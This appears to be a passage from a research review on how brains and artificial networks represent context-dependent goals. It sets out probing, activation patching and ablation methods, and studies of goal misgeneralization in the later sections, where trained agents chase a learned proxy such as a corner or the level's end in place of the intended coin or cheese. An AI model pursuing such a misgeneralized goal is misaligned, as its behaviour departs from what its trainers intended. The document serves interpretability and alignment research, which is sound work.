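The researchers increased α from 0 to 1 in small steps and located the resting states at each step. If the states moved smoothly from their positions in task A to those in task B, they counted them as one shared motif. A sudden jump suggested separate motifs, although the states might have moved smoothly along a different path between the two inputs. Networks nearly ten times larger, with no noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

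This work built on an earlier network that had learned 20 tasks and developed clusters of units. Silencing one cluster made that network worse at the tasks that relied on a particular computation but didn't affect the others. Driscoll and colleagues found that silencing a cluster disrupts the resting states of one motif and leaves most others intact. When they silenced a cluster involved in delayed responses, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally, but the direction it had stored no longer reached the output.

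Two of the earlier network's tasks resembled the colour-or-motion task. In these tasks, one group of units was active mainly in the first context, another mainly in the second, and a third in both. Silencing either of the first two groups ruined performance in its own context but not in the other, a double dissociation. Silencing the third impaired all the decision tasks. The network therefore had a separable component for selecting each kind of evidence and a shared component for deciding. It used early suppression, with the rule input for each context inhibiting the other context's group.

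Each of these clusters is a module that performs a computation, and most tasks use several of them. Removing the "respond in the opposite direction" cluster damages every task that needs it, so a researcher could not delete MemoryAnti alone this way. Driscoll and colleagues found these clusters in networks whose units could take only positive values. When units could also take negative values, the tasks fell into similar groups, but the clusters no longer lined up with individual units, so silencing units one at a time could miss the modules.

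A network may need only a new rule input to learn a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze all the existing connections, and found that the networks could learn MemoryAnti through changes to its rule input alone. Prior training on two tasks, one that required opposite responses and one that required memory, worked about as well as training on all 14. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction learned MemoryAnti more slowly.

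In the earlier 20-task network, researchers could sometimes produce the rule input for one task by adding and subtracting the inputs for others. Adding the inputs for "respond in the opposite direction" and "respond after a delay", then subtracting the input for "respond", made the network respond in the opposite direction after a delay, although each task had its own input during training. The same approach failed for a family of tasks that involved matching two stimuli.

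Networks share subspaces across some tasks but not all. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports on 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks, and the explicit task cue became mostly redundant for those four. For the fifth task, which presented the options in sequence and so required the networks to remember them, they used a nearly separate subspace.

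### Inferring the rule from mistakes

In *Flexible gating between subspaces in a neural network model*, Liu and Wang (2024) trained networks that had to infer the rule, unlike the networks with rule inputs. They used a version of the Wisconsin card sorting task with two rules, matching a reference card by colour or by shape.

Each network had two modules. A "PFC" module, named after the prefrontal cortex, received feedback about the previous trial and learned to output the current rule. A sensorimotor module received the cards and learned to choose one. Liu and Wang built this division into the networks, so it is not evidence that training produces separate modules for rules and actions. The findings concern how the modules learned to store, change and apply the rule.

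The rule module had two stable patterns of activity, one for each rule. Some neurons were active for a particular rule, and the two groups suppressed each other. Other neurons responded to the combination of an error and a rule. If the network makes a mistake while the colour rule is active, the colour-rule neurons have already excited the "error and shape" neurons and, through inhibitory neurons, suppressed the "error and colour" neurons. The error signal therefore activates mainly the "error and shape" neurons. These excite the shape-rule neurons, which then suppress the colour-rule neurons. After the next error, the corresponding connections switch the network back to the colour rule, so the same error signal can switch the rule in either direction.

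The rule module then gates the sensorimotor module. Its neurons excite sensorimotor neurons that prefer the current rule and, through inhibitory neurons, suppress those that prefer the other rule. When Liu and Wang silenced one class of these inhibitory neurons in the sensorimotor module, performance fell to chance. The silencing also reduced the angle between the two rules' subspaces in networks where inhibition subtracts from a neuron's input, but did not change it significantly in networks where inhibition divides the input.

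The stored rule depended on both modules. When Liu and Wang cut the connections between them, activity in the rule module died away in 42 of the 52 networks that switched rules quickly and in all 28 that switched slowly. Most of the excitation in the rule module came from its own neurons, but in most networks this was not enough to sustain the rule. A researcher who ablated the sensorimotor module in one of these networks might conclude that it stored the rule, when it only helped keep the rule active.

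Networks with near-perfect accuracy switched after one error, while those that stopped training at 80% accuracy switched gradually. The difference makes sense if an error counts as evidence that the rule has changed. By Bayes' rule, an error multiplies the odds of a change by

P(error | rule changed) / P(error | rule unchanged)

For example, suppose an animal following the right rule makes errors on 5% of easy trials and 40% of hard ones, but on 80% of both after the rule changes. An error on an easy trial then multiplies the odds of a change by 16, while an error on a hard trial only doubles them. Liu and Wang cite an experiment in which people treated errors on easy trials as stronger evidence of a change. Tafazoli and colleagues' monkeys may have switched slowly for a similar reason. They often made mistakes even late in a block, so a single error was weak evidence of a change.

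Switching can also get faster with practice. *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning* (2026) describes a task in which the reward context biased monkeys' choices. Each context shifted prefrontal activity along the direction that represents accumulated evidence, so a fixed readout could produce different choices. For example, if positive values mean "right", a shift of +0.3 turns evidence of −0.1, which favours left, into +0.2, which favours right. As the monkeys learned to adjust after one trial, this activity moved between contexts faster.

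### Gates on working memory

A rule can also be in working memory without controlling behaviour. A driver who hears "turn left at the church" has to store the instruction, keep the radio from displacing it and act on it only at the church. *Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024), a review of how people adapt their behaviour to their goals, describes models that do this using gates into and out of working memory.

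In a simple version, m is the content of working memory and x is new information:

m(t) = i(t)x(t) + (1 − i(t))m(t − 1)

control signal = o(t)m(t)

The input gate i and the output gate o are each 0 or 1. When the driver hears the instruction, i = 1 stores it. On the way to the church, i = 0 protects the stored instruction and o = 0 keeps it from affecting the steering. At the church, o = 1 lets the instruction take effect. Early suppression and late selection, by contrast, concern what happens to evidence before a decision.

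Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank developed an influential model of this kind, the prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia working memory model (PBWM). In it, the prefrontal cortex maintains information, and the basal ganglia operate the gates through the thalamus. The basal ganglia normally hold a planned movement in check and release it by lifting that inhibition. In the model, a parallel circuit controls the contents of working memory in the same way. Dopamine signals related to predicted reward train the gates.

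The model contains several such circuits, and the output of one can influence the gates of another, which allows for rules about rules. For example, "at work" might determine whether a ringing phone retrieves the rule "answer it" or "silence it". According to Badre, brain imaging and studies of patients support a role for the basal ganglia in gating, and other evidence supports the role of dopamine.

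In people, learning when to open the gates also seems to be separate from learning what passes through them. In experiments that Badre reviews, people performed a new task inefficiently when they carried over an unsuitable gating strategy, whether or not the stimuli or rules had changed. If artificial networks work the same way, a researcher might find the right goal content, replace it and see no change in behaviour because the output gate is closed.

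### The costs of sharing

Sharing circuits between tasks makes new tasks easier to learn, but it also lets tasks interfere with one another. Someone who talks while typing a message may say a word they meant to type, because speech and typing draw on the same words. Badre reports a similar trade-off in simulations, where networks with shared representations learned new tasks faster, but networks with a separate pathway for each task were better at doing two at once.

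Some tasks also cannot be solved by adding separate contributions from the context and the stimulus. Let c be +1 for "respond towards the stimulus" and −1 for "respond away from it", and let x be +1 for a stimulus on the right and −1 for one on the left. The correct response is cx, where +1 means right. Suppose a fixed readout computes ac + bx and chooses right when the result is positive. The result must be positive both when c = x = 1, which requires a + b > 0, and when c = x = −1, which requires −(a + b) > 0. These conditions contradict each other, so the network must have either a gate that changes the effect of x or activity that represents the combination of c and x.

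The brain appears to represent such combinations. Badre describes scalp recordings that contained separate signals for the stimulus, the rule and the response, and a signal for their particular combination. The strength of the combined signal was among the best predictors of how fast people responded. Brain-imaging probes that work in one context also often fail in another, even in the prefrontal cortex.

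People are generally slower and less accurate just after a task changes, an effect called a switch cost. In an experiment that Badre reviews, the switch cost was larger when only part of the task changed than when everything did. If a task were only a set of independent parts, the opposite should happen. Combined representations may explain this result, probably because the repeated parts reactivate the previous combination, which then competes with the new one.

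Traces of irrelevant information also remain. In Tafazoli and colleagues' shape task, a weak colour signal persisted in the lateral prefrontal cortex, in the same format as in C1. Driscoll and colleagues found that resting states from other tasks often persisted during the current one. These states did not disrupt the current task because the network's activity stayed closer to the relevant states. Finding the mechanism for a goal therefore does not show that the goal is active.

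Badre suggests that practice may gradually replace flexible combinations of shared parts with specialised representations of whole tasks, which could be how controlled behaviour becomes automatic. However, Tafazoli and colleagues' monkeys had practised for months, and their prefrontal cortex still used the same colour representation across tasks. The researchers suspect this is because the monkeys kept having to work out which task they were doing.

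## Turning the brain models into tests for artificial networks

In the colour-or-motion task, the same dots could call for a different eye movement in each context, so the context had to account for the difference. A researcher can set up the same comparison in an artificial network and then overwrite the activity that differs, more precisely than any experiment on a monkey allows. These steps, together with the other tests neuroscientists have used, give a procedure for finding where a context-gated goal is represented and what selects it.

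### A search procedure

Suppose an agent receives the instruction "key" or "ball" and then a picture of a room that contains both objects. The researcher runs the agent on each picture twice, once with each instruction, so any difference in activity comes from the instruction. The two goals should require different moves, because if both objects are on the left, the agent goes left either way and the researcher can't tell whether an intervention switched its goal.

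The maze agent receives no separate instruction, so the closest substitute is a pair of mazes that differ as little as possible but lead it to different places.

The next step is to find where the network represents the context. This means finding the earliest layer at which a probe can decode the instruction from the activity that produces the move, which is more informative than decoding it from the tokens that state it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, and testing the probes on data that differ from the training data. Here, the test data could include new rooms and new wordings of the instruction.

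The researcher then patches the site that the probe has identified, copying its activity from the "ball" run into the "key" run on the same picture. If F is the probability that the agent moves towards the ball, the size of the switch is

(F(patched) − F(key)) / (F(ball) − F(key))

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it switched the agent completely. For example, if F is 0.1 with the instruction "key", 0.9 with "ball" and 0.7 after the patch, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

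Taking the activity from a run with a different picture can show what the patch carries. Suppose the ball is on the left in that run, but in the run that receives the patch, the ball is on the right and the key is straight ahead. If the patched agent goes right, the patch carried the identity of the object to fetch, and later components computed its location. If the agent goes left, the patch carried a location.

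Patching can also distinguish early suppression from late selection. In both of the small networks that choose by motion or colour, motion evidence of +0.4 produces an output of +0.4 in the motion context. In the suppression network, colour evidence of +0.8 or −0.8 sets the colour unit to 1.8 or 0.2 in the colour context. Copying these values into the motion context, where the unit would be 0, changes the output to +2.2 or +0.6. The colour evidence affects the output because the patch inserts it after the network's suppression step. In the late-selection network, the selection vector is (1, 0) in the motion context, so the output stays at +0.4 whatever colour value the researcher inserts.

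Another test is to train a probe in one context and use it in the other, as Tafazoli and colleagues did with their two colour tasks. If a probe for the key's location works under "key" but fails under "ball", training a new probe under "ball" can help show why. If the new probe works, the network still represents the location but along different directions. If it fails too, the network has probably suppressed the location, although a more complex probe might still find it.

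Finding irrelevant evidence in a network's activity with a probe does not rule out a gate that acts on the input. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) demonstrated this in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, using recurrent networks whose connections were too simple for context to change the selection vector. These networks could ignore irrelevant evidence only by changing the input vector. The analysis that Mante and colleagues had used still found that evidence in the networks' activity, because it remained in directions at right angles to the selection vector.

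Finally, the researcher ablates the components or subspaces that the earlier tests identified and measures performance on each goal separately. Testing a skill the goals share, such as getting round furniture, shows whether the ablation has also damaged shared machinery. Ablating a component that the network uses may still have little effect, because other components sometimes take over its job, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. They also report that a set of components can account for a network's average performance on a task but not for its behaviour on individual inputs.

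The three accounts of context-dependent behaviour make different predictions for these tests.

| Test | Separate modules | Reconfiguration | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the context | Works | Works | Works, because the context is part of the situation |
| Patch the context signal | The network competently pursues the other goal, even in unfamiliar situations | Same as for separate modules | The response changes, but suits the other goal only in familiar situations |
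| Patch in a different target | The network pursues the new target, and each goal has its own site | The network pursues the new target, and one site can serve both goals | No patch makes the network pursue a new target competently |
| Use a probe for the target in the other context | Fails if each goal has its own subspace | Usually works | May read features of the situation, but they do not act as a target |
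| Ablate what is active for goal A | A fails and B survives, and the reverse for B | Both goals suffer | Certain responses fail, whichever goal they seemed to serve |

Reading the context does not favour any account. Patching helps to identify habits, provided the researcher includes situations that training never paired with the goal. Ablation is the best way to separate the first two accounts, but only if the researcher also ablates subspaces, since modules need not line up with individual units. A network may match different columns for different goals or at different stages of processing.

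### Gates in a small transformer

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* to look for input and output gates in a transformer. One of them, Michael Frank, had helped develop PBWM, the model in which the basal ganglia control what enters and leaves working memory. The transformer had no such gates built in, so the researchers wanted to know whether training would produce them.

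Psychologists use the reference-back task to study working memory in people. In a version adapted for artificial networks, the model must track two registers, each of which holds one symbol. It reads a sequence in which each entry contains an instruction, a register and a symbol. The model must answer "same" if the symbol matches the one already in that register and "different" if it doesn't. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. If it is "ignore", the register stays as it was.

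For example, suppose register 0 holds symbol 4 and register 1 holds symbol 3. If the next entry is "store, register 0, symbol 5", the correct answer is "different", and register 0 is updated to 5. If the entry after that is "ignore, register 1, symbol 4", the answer is again "different", but register 1 still holds 3. If "ignore, register 0, symbol 5" comes next, the answer is "same".

Each sequence required ten answers. Always answering "different" would be right about 66% of the time. The best shortcut the researchers tried, which reached 80%, was to answer "same" whenever the sequence contained a "store" entry with the same register and symbol, even if a later entry had replaced that symbol.

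The model had two layers with two attention heads each, and no feed-forward layers. In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from the token's current state. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the attention that token i pays to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

where qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j, and the sum covers all the tokens that token i can attend to. The head then adds up the values of those tokens, weighted by attention.

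A simplified example shows how this can act as a pair of gates. Suppose an entry has the key (1, 0) if it stored a symbol in register 0, (0, 1) if it stored one in register 1, and (0, 0) if its instruction was "ignore". With one entry of each kind, a query of (5, 0) gives scores of 5, 0 and 0, so about 99% of the attention goes to the symbol in register 0. Changing the query to (0, 5) retrieves the symbol in register 1, so the query acts as an output gate. If the first entry's instruction changes from "store" to "ignore", its key becomes (0, 0) and the query (5, 0) no longer gives it more attention than the others. The key therefore acts as an input gate.

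Traylor and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a trained model that answered every test question correctly. The model's first layer gathered each entry's information at the position of its symbol, with 85.8% of the attention on that entry and 14.2% on other entries. The second layer then looked up the stored symbol.

| Entries the second layer could attend to | Average share of its attention |
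|---|---|
| The entry that last stored a symbol in the relevant register | 70.2% |
| Entries with "store" | 86.8% |
| Entries with "ignore" | 0.4% |
| Entries for the relevant register | 92.5% |
| Entries for the other register | 3.3% |

The categories in the table overlap, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

To test whether the keys and queries caused the answers, the researchers used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. They changed "store" to "ignore" in the entry that held the relevant symbol, then copied only that entry's new second-layer keys into the run on the original sequence. The model's attention moved away from the entry in every case. It also moved away when they changed the entry's register instead. Making the same change to an older entry, whose symbol the model no longer needed, did not have this effect.

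The researchers then left the keys unchanged and patched the query to change the register in question. Attention moved from the original entry to the one that held the other register's symbol, and the model correctly compared the new symbol with that one every time. Changing the instruction or the symbol in the query did not affect attention, and no change to the query made the model attend to an "ignore" entry.

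These are strong causal results for this model. The resemblance to the brain models comes partly from the architecture, because every attention head has separate keys and queries, but the architecture does not determine what they contain. For example, the model could have attended to all the earlier symbols and checked whether any matched. The brain models suggested separate controls for storing and retrieving, each tied to a particular register, and the researchers found both.

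They also trained 20 more models from different random starting weights. Five were always correct on the test data, and the other 15 were correct 94% to 99.99% of the time. Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both patching tests less than halfway through training. Many of the imperfect models failed the patching tests, with scores as low as 49%, even though they performed the task far better than any shortcut the researchers had tried. These models may use some other strategy, so good performance on the task does not guarantee that a network has the gates.

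It is also unclear whether the gates would work outside the training conditions. Traylor and colleagues did not test more registers or new symbols. They cite earlier work in which similar transformers learned a simpler task, with one register and two symbols, but struggled on sequences unlike those in training.

Larger models may also need other mechanisms. The reference-back task gives the model an explicit instruction and register, whereas *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies transformers that must infer which of several causal structures produced a sequence. Two-layer attention-only transformers could not solve the inference task, while a hand-built three-layer one performed as well as trained ones. In the reference-back task, the registers determine which symbol matters, but the model's goal is always to answer "same" or "different". That experiment shows that ideas from neuroscience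 can help researchers find a gate on memory, but it does not test whether a network switches between goals in the same way.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

A monkey that has worked out the current rule has to remember it, because the feedback that revealed it is gone. A transformer, however, can attend to any earlier part of its input, up to a maximum length. *GATE* (2025) proposes a model of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. It says that retaining a representation of every time step, as transformers do in memory tasks, is biologically implausible.

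A transformer therefore does not need to hold a rule in sustained activity. If an instruction comes at the start of a long text, the network can wait to attend to it until it matters, and a search for a rule signal in the tokens before that point may find nothing. Patching a single later token may also fail, because other tokens can still draw on the original instruction. A researcher may have to patch every token that carries the instruction, or prevent later tokens from attending to it.

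In the simple model of working memory, a closed input gate keeps ignored information out altogether. In Traylor and colleagues' transformer, an ignored symbol stays in the sequence, but its key keeps the second layer from retrieving it. A researcher might therefore find a goal's content intact in a context where it has no influence, and could make the network use it again by changing only a key.

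A transformer's working memory is limited even though it can attend to everything in its context. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) examines the N-back task, in which a model must judge whether the current item matches the one N places earlier. Accuracy fell as N increased, and the paper attributes the limit to the attention mechanism that also makes good performance possible. A transformer can therefore fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context, much as a person can lose track of one.

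*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) objects more broadly that transformers resemble the hippocampus and lack a mechanism for executive gating. On this view, attention is good at relating items in a sequence and completing patterns, but it has no equivalent of the gates that the basal ganglia operate. Traylor and colleagues' model also has no part dedicated to gating, yet its attention heads developed a gating mechanism during training. An artificial network can therefore perform a function without the corresponding brain structure, so a search for gates should start from what a gate does rather than where it is in the brain.

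Brains also work under constraints that artificial networks may not share. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* finds that the way a network represents relevant and irrelevant stimuli depends on how noisy its activity is and how strongly that activity is penalized. As monkeys learned a task, activity in their prefrontal cortex changed in a way consistent with a strategy of representing as little as possible. A network without a penalty on activity is under less pressure to suppress irrelevant stimuli, so even conclusive results in monkeys would give little reason to expect suppression in a language model.

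Some of the measurements cannot be made in transformers either. Pagan and colleagues could distinguish between mechanisms because recurrent activity takes time to settle after each pulse of evidence. A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, so it has no settling period to measure. A researcher can still check at which layer the context begins to change the effect of the evidence.

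### Can internal tests identify a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard would doubt the procedure even if the comparison with brains were perfect, because of a problem they call multiple realisability. If unrelated mechanisms can implement the same goal, they may share no internal sign of it for a probe to learn.

To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task was to distinguish two clusters of artificial data points that a straight boundary could separate, so every network could learn its task. They then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of probe could be responsible for this result, but conclude that goals are not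 directly encoded.

A smaller example shows why raw weights can be hard to interpret. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. One task requires the product of the weights to be +6, and the other −6. Networks trained on the first task might have weights (2, 3) or (−2, −3), and those trained on the second might have (2, −3) or (−2, 3). No linear probe on the two weights can classify all four networks correctly, but the product of the weights identifies the task. Larger networks can rearrange their weights in many more ways without changing what they compute. The probes' failure therefore shows only that they could not find a common code across networks, and an individual network may still encode its task. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

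The search procedure mostly avoids this problem because it compares two contexts within one network. The weights are the same in both runs, so each unit and direction has the same connections, and the researcher does not need a code that other networks share. When Langdon and Engel repeatedly fitted small circuits to the same network, the best fits had almost the same connections, with an average correlation of 0.98. Across their 200 networks, connections varied about four times as much as they did between fits to one network. A circuit from one of their three clusters explained the activity less well when they fitted it to a network from another cluster.

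The objection does limit how far a result generalises, because finding a gate in one network does not show where it will be in another, even one with the same training, as Traylor and colleagues' 20 additional models suggest. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings found qualitatively different solutions to the same task, and compares this to multiple realisability. But the variety may be manageable, since the solutions fell into a handful of types when the researchers reduced each network's activity to a simple graph of its computation.

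Multiple realisability can also arise within one network. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a single system may have several algorithms for pursuing the same goal. For example, an agent might use one mechanism to reach a ball it can see and another to search for a hidden one. If a patch works only when the ball is visible, the researcher has not located everything that makes the agent pursue it. Researchers can look for such differences by reporting results separately for each type of situation, but some mechanisms may appear only in untested situations.

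Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is externalism, the view that a goal depends partly on the world outside the agent. The mouse that finds cheese while tracking only something yellow is one example. In another, an astronaut sets out for the Evening Star, and an astronomer tells her that she is going to Venus. Both names refer to the same planet, but examining the astronaut's brain would not reveal this.

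This matters little for redirecting an agent. Changing the destination in the astronaut's navigation plan would change her course whichever name she used for the planet. It matters more for predicting what an agent will do in a new environment. Patching results for the mouse would hold in every maze with yellow cheese but mislead in a maze with white cheese. Testing the mouse with white cheese and with yellow objects that are not cheese would show whether it follows the cheese or the colour, but it could always be following something else that the experimenter has not considered.

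Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers make their assumptions clear. They would prefer to study how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals the agents have. That avoids the problem of labelling an internal signal, but a simulation that omits the cue for a dormant goal will not reveal the goal. A search of the network's internals might still find a trace of it.

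## A maze-solving network with two goals

Training can give a network context-dependent goals by accident, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one game, a coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

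Their formal definition uses only the agent's behaviour. Let τ be the agent's path, p_agt(τ) the probability of that path if an agent pursuing some goal produced it, and p_dev(τ) its probability if an arbitrary rule did. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when it started somewhere new.

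The definition doesn't specify what the network represents. The coin agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or just moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent continued through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. It seems to have learned to move right, the kind of habit Garriga-Alonso expects to find in trained networks.

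### How the maze agent learned

In the maze game, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always exactly in the top-right corner, it learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. Evan Hubinger had earlier suggested using such a navigation task to produce goal misgeneralization, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the game.

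They also trained 15 networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, with the cheese placed at random within the top-right n × n squares of the maze. Networks trained with a larger region were better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

Mini and colleagues studied the network with n = 5, which was trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 top-right corner of the maze. Moving up and right brought the mouse close to the cheese, but heading only for the corner would often have missed it, so training favored responding to the cheese as well as to the location.

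The network receives the whole maze as a 64 × 64 pixel image and chooses among five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory, so it computes every move from the current image alone. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. Each activation mostly reflects the corresponding part of the maze.

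### What shard theory predicted

The researchers studied the maze agent to test shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form through reward. For example, if seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend, become stronger and more general. *Shard Theory* also applies this idea to artificial agents and tries to explain their values by the rewards they received.

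*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging the theory's claims separately. In comments on their original post, Mini and colleagues list several claims relevant to the maze agent. According to these claims, an agent should have multiple goals that are active in different contexts. Which goal is active should depend on how closely the situation resembles those in which the agent earned rewards. Each goal should consist of smaller circuits that a researcher can manipulate separately.

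Before the project began, Turner, who supervised it, proposed a more specific test, which was to check whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that only seeks to reach its reward soon should respond to the number of steps, because it cannot walk through walls. A drive triggered by nearby cheese could also respond to how close the cheese looks in the image.

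### Predicting where the mouse will go

To test these predictions, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the 5 × 5 corner and the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The two paths split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

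The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the outcome from three distances:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)))

Here the d's are the distances and the b's are coefficients fitted to the data. The predictions were 82.4% accurate on mazes not used for fitting. All three distances had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger.

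| Distance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse's choice depends most on how close the cheese is to the corner. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, while in another it didn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther away. Shard theory predicts this because the agent had earned rewards only near the corner. But almost any account of learning implies that a network will behave more as it did in training when the image looks more like a training image, so the prediction is not very distinctive.

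Turner's prediction about straight-line distance has weaker support. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of mazes, straight-line distance did not improve some of the regressions. Mini and colleagues also examined the 13 networks with n from 3 to 15 and found that the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The other two distances had negative coefficients in all 13.

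The regression shows that the choice depends on the maze, but an agent with a single scale of value could also produce this pattern by valuing both the cheese and the corner and discounting each by its distance. "The corner" also poorly describes where the mouse goes when it ignores the cheese. In some mazes the mouse settles well below the corner, and Mini and colleagues admit that they first dismissed these cases as exceptions because they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal.

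### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations each, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and found 11 channels whose pattern of activity moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they patched all 11 with activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the patch should matter only when the other maze has its cheese elsewhere. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. In the examples they show, the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were where it had been in the other maze. The patch therefore seems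 to carry a location, although the 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else about the maze.

The result was weaker when the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
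| Other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, and that difference was smaller than Mini and colleagues had expected. The average includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice, so it can hide a large change at the decision square.

The best-known result came from setting the activation at one point in channel 55 to +5.5 and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed towards the corresponding location in the maze. Cheese normally produces activations of about 0.6 in this channel, so the edit was roughly nine times the usual strength, but the rest of the network could still use the new target to navigate. This is hard to explain if the cheese-seeking consists only of learned habits.

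To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the shortest path to the target:

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

where t is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all possible targets was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. These figures are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a single deviation only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 the figure would be 2.6%. A mouse that hesitates or turns back may still arrive, but the measure counts only the direct route.

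The edits worked best for targets near the path to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues informally estimated that they could send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%. Real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

A reader of the original post objected that channel 55 might represent the agent's belief about where the cheese is, rather than a motivation to get it. Turner replied that a motivation has to consist of simpler computations, and that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as redirecting its cheese-seeking. The distinction makes little difference to an experimenter who wants to redirect the mouse. It matters more for finding out whether the goal is active, because a channel could encode the cheese's location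 while the mouse heads for the corner.

When the researchers patched in activity from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored the patched location and went towards the corner. The 11 channels therefore appear to hold the location of a possible target, and other parts of the network help determine whether the mouse pursues it.

Some evidence also supports the smaller circuits that shard theory predicts. Editing channel 42 affected a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55 did. When one of the researchers, Peli Grietzer, set channel 55 to zero, cheese-seeking became slightly weaker in dozens of mazes and nothing else visibly changed. Separate circuits would produce both results, but the researchers judged them by eye and did not work out how later layers use the channels.

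### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed the whole layer at once with steering vectors. To compute the cheese vector, they ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese present and once without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

v_cheese = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

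They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step. At the starting square, this must give the activations for a maze without cheese. That isn't guaranteed once the mouse moves, because the image changes while the vector stays the same. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square still fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually took the path towards the corner instead. Random vectors of similar size made its movements incoherent.

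Subtracting the cheese vector might have reduced a general desire for cheese or hidden the cheese at one location. Two results favour the second explanation. If the vector controlled a general desire, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had almost exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, although in others the mouse behaved differently. Subtracting the vector therefore seems mostly to remove goal content, so it provides only weak evidence about the gate.

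Turner found the top-right vector by a similar comparison. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when it could reach a square closer to the extreme corner. Turner therefore added a corridor to that corner and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the modified one:

v_top-right = activations with the corridor − activations without it

Adding this vector sent the mouse to the corner more often, including in mazes where it had stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in others, although one from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Multiplying the vector by 0.5 had a minor effect in one maze, while multiplying it by 20 made the mouse move senselessly.

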